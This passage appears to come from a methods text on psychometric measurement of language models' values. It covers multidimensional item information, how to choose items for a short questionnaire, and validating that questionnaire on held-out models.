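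Researchers with enough models can calculate information in several dimensions. With two uncorrelated factors, an item's information about a respondent's position in the direction α is

(a₁cos α + a₂sin α)²P(1 − P)

where a₁ and a₂ are its discriminations on the two factors. The item about novelty gives no information at 0° but up to 1.28 units at 90°. The four items that survive one-trait pruning give a total of 5.1 units along the first axis and none along the second, while the four items chosen by quota give 2.6 in every direction. A sensible rule is to choose the set whose least informative direction is as informative as possible. If one factor is refusal, the model should include it, but the rule should apply only to the value factors.

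Statistical models with several traits already exist for ability tests. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026), for example, gives each language model several abilities. The extra discrimination parameters are harder to estimate from a few dozen language models, so the warning from the split-half results applies even more strongly.

Finally, researchers should test the short questionnaire on models that played no part in choosing the items, preferably from developers whose models they left out of that step entirely. They have to give these models the full pool at least once, including the items they plan to drop, so that they can compare the short and full versions. They should compare the whole pattern of correlations and each model's position on every factor, because total scores can agree almost perfectly even when the short version misses a factor. In the ten-item example, the short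 version would place new models accurately on care against wealth, but its scores would be unrelated to their positions on novelty against obedience.
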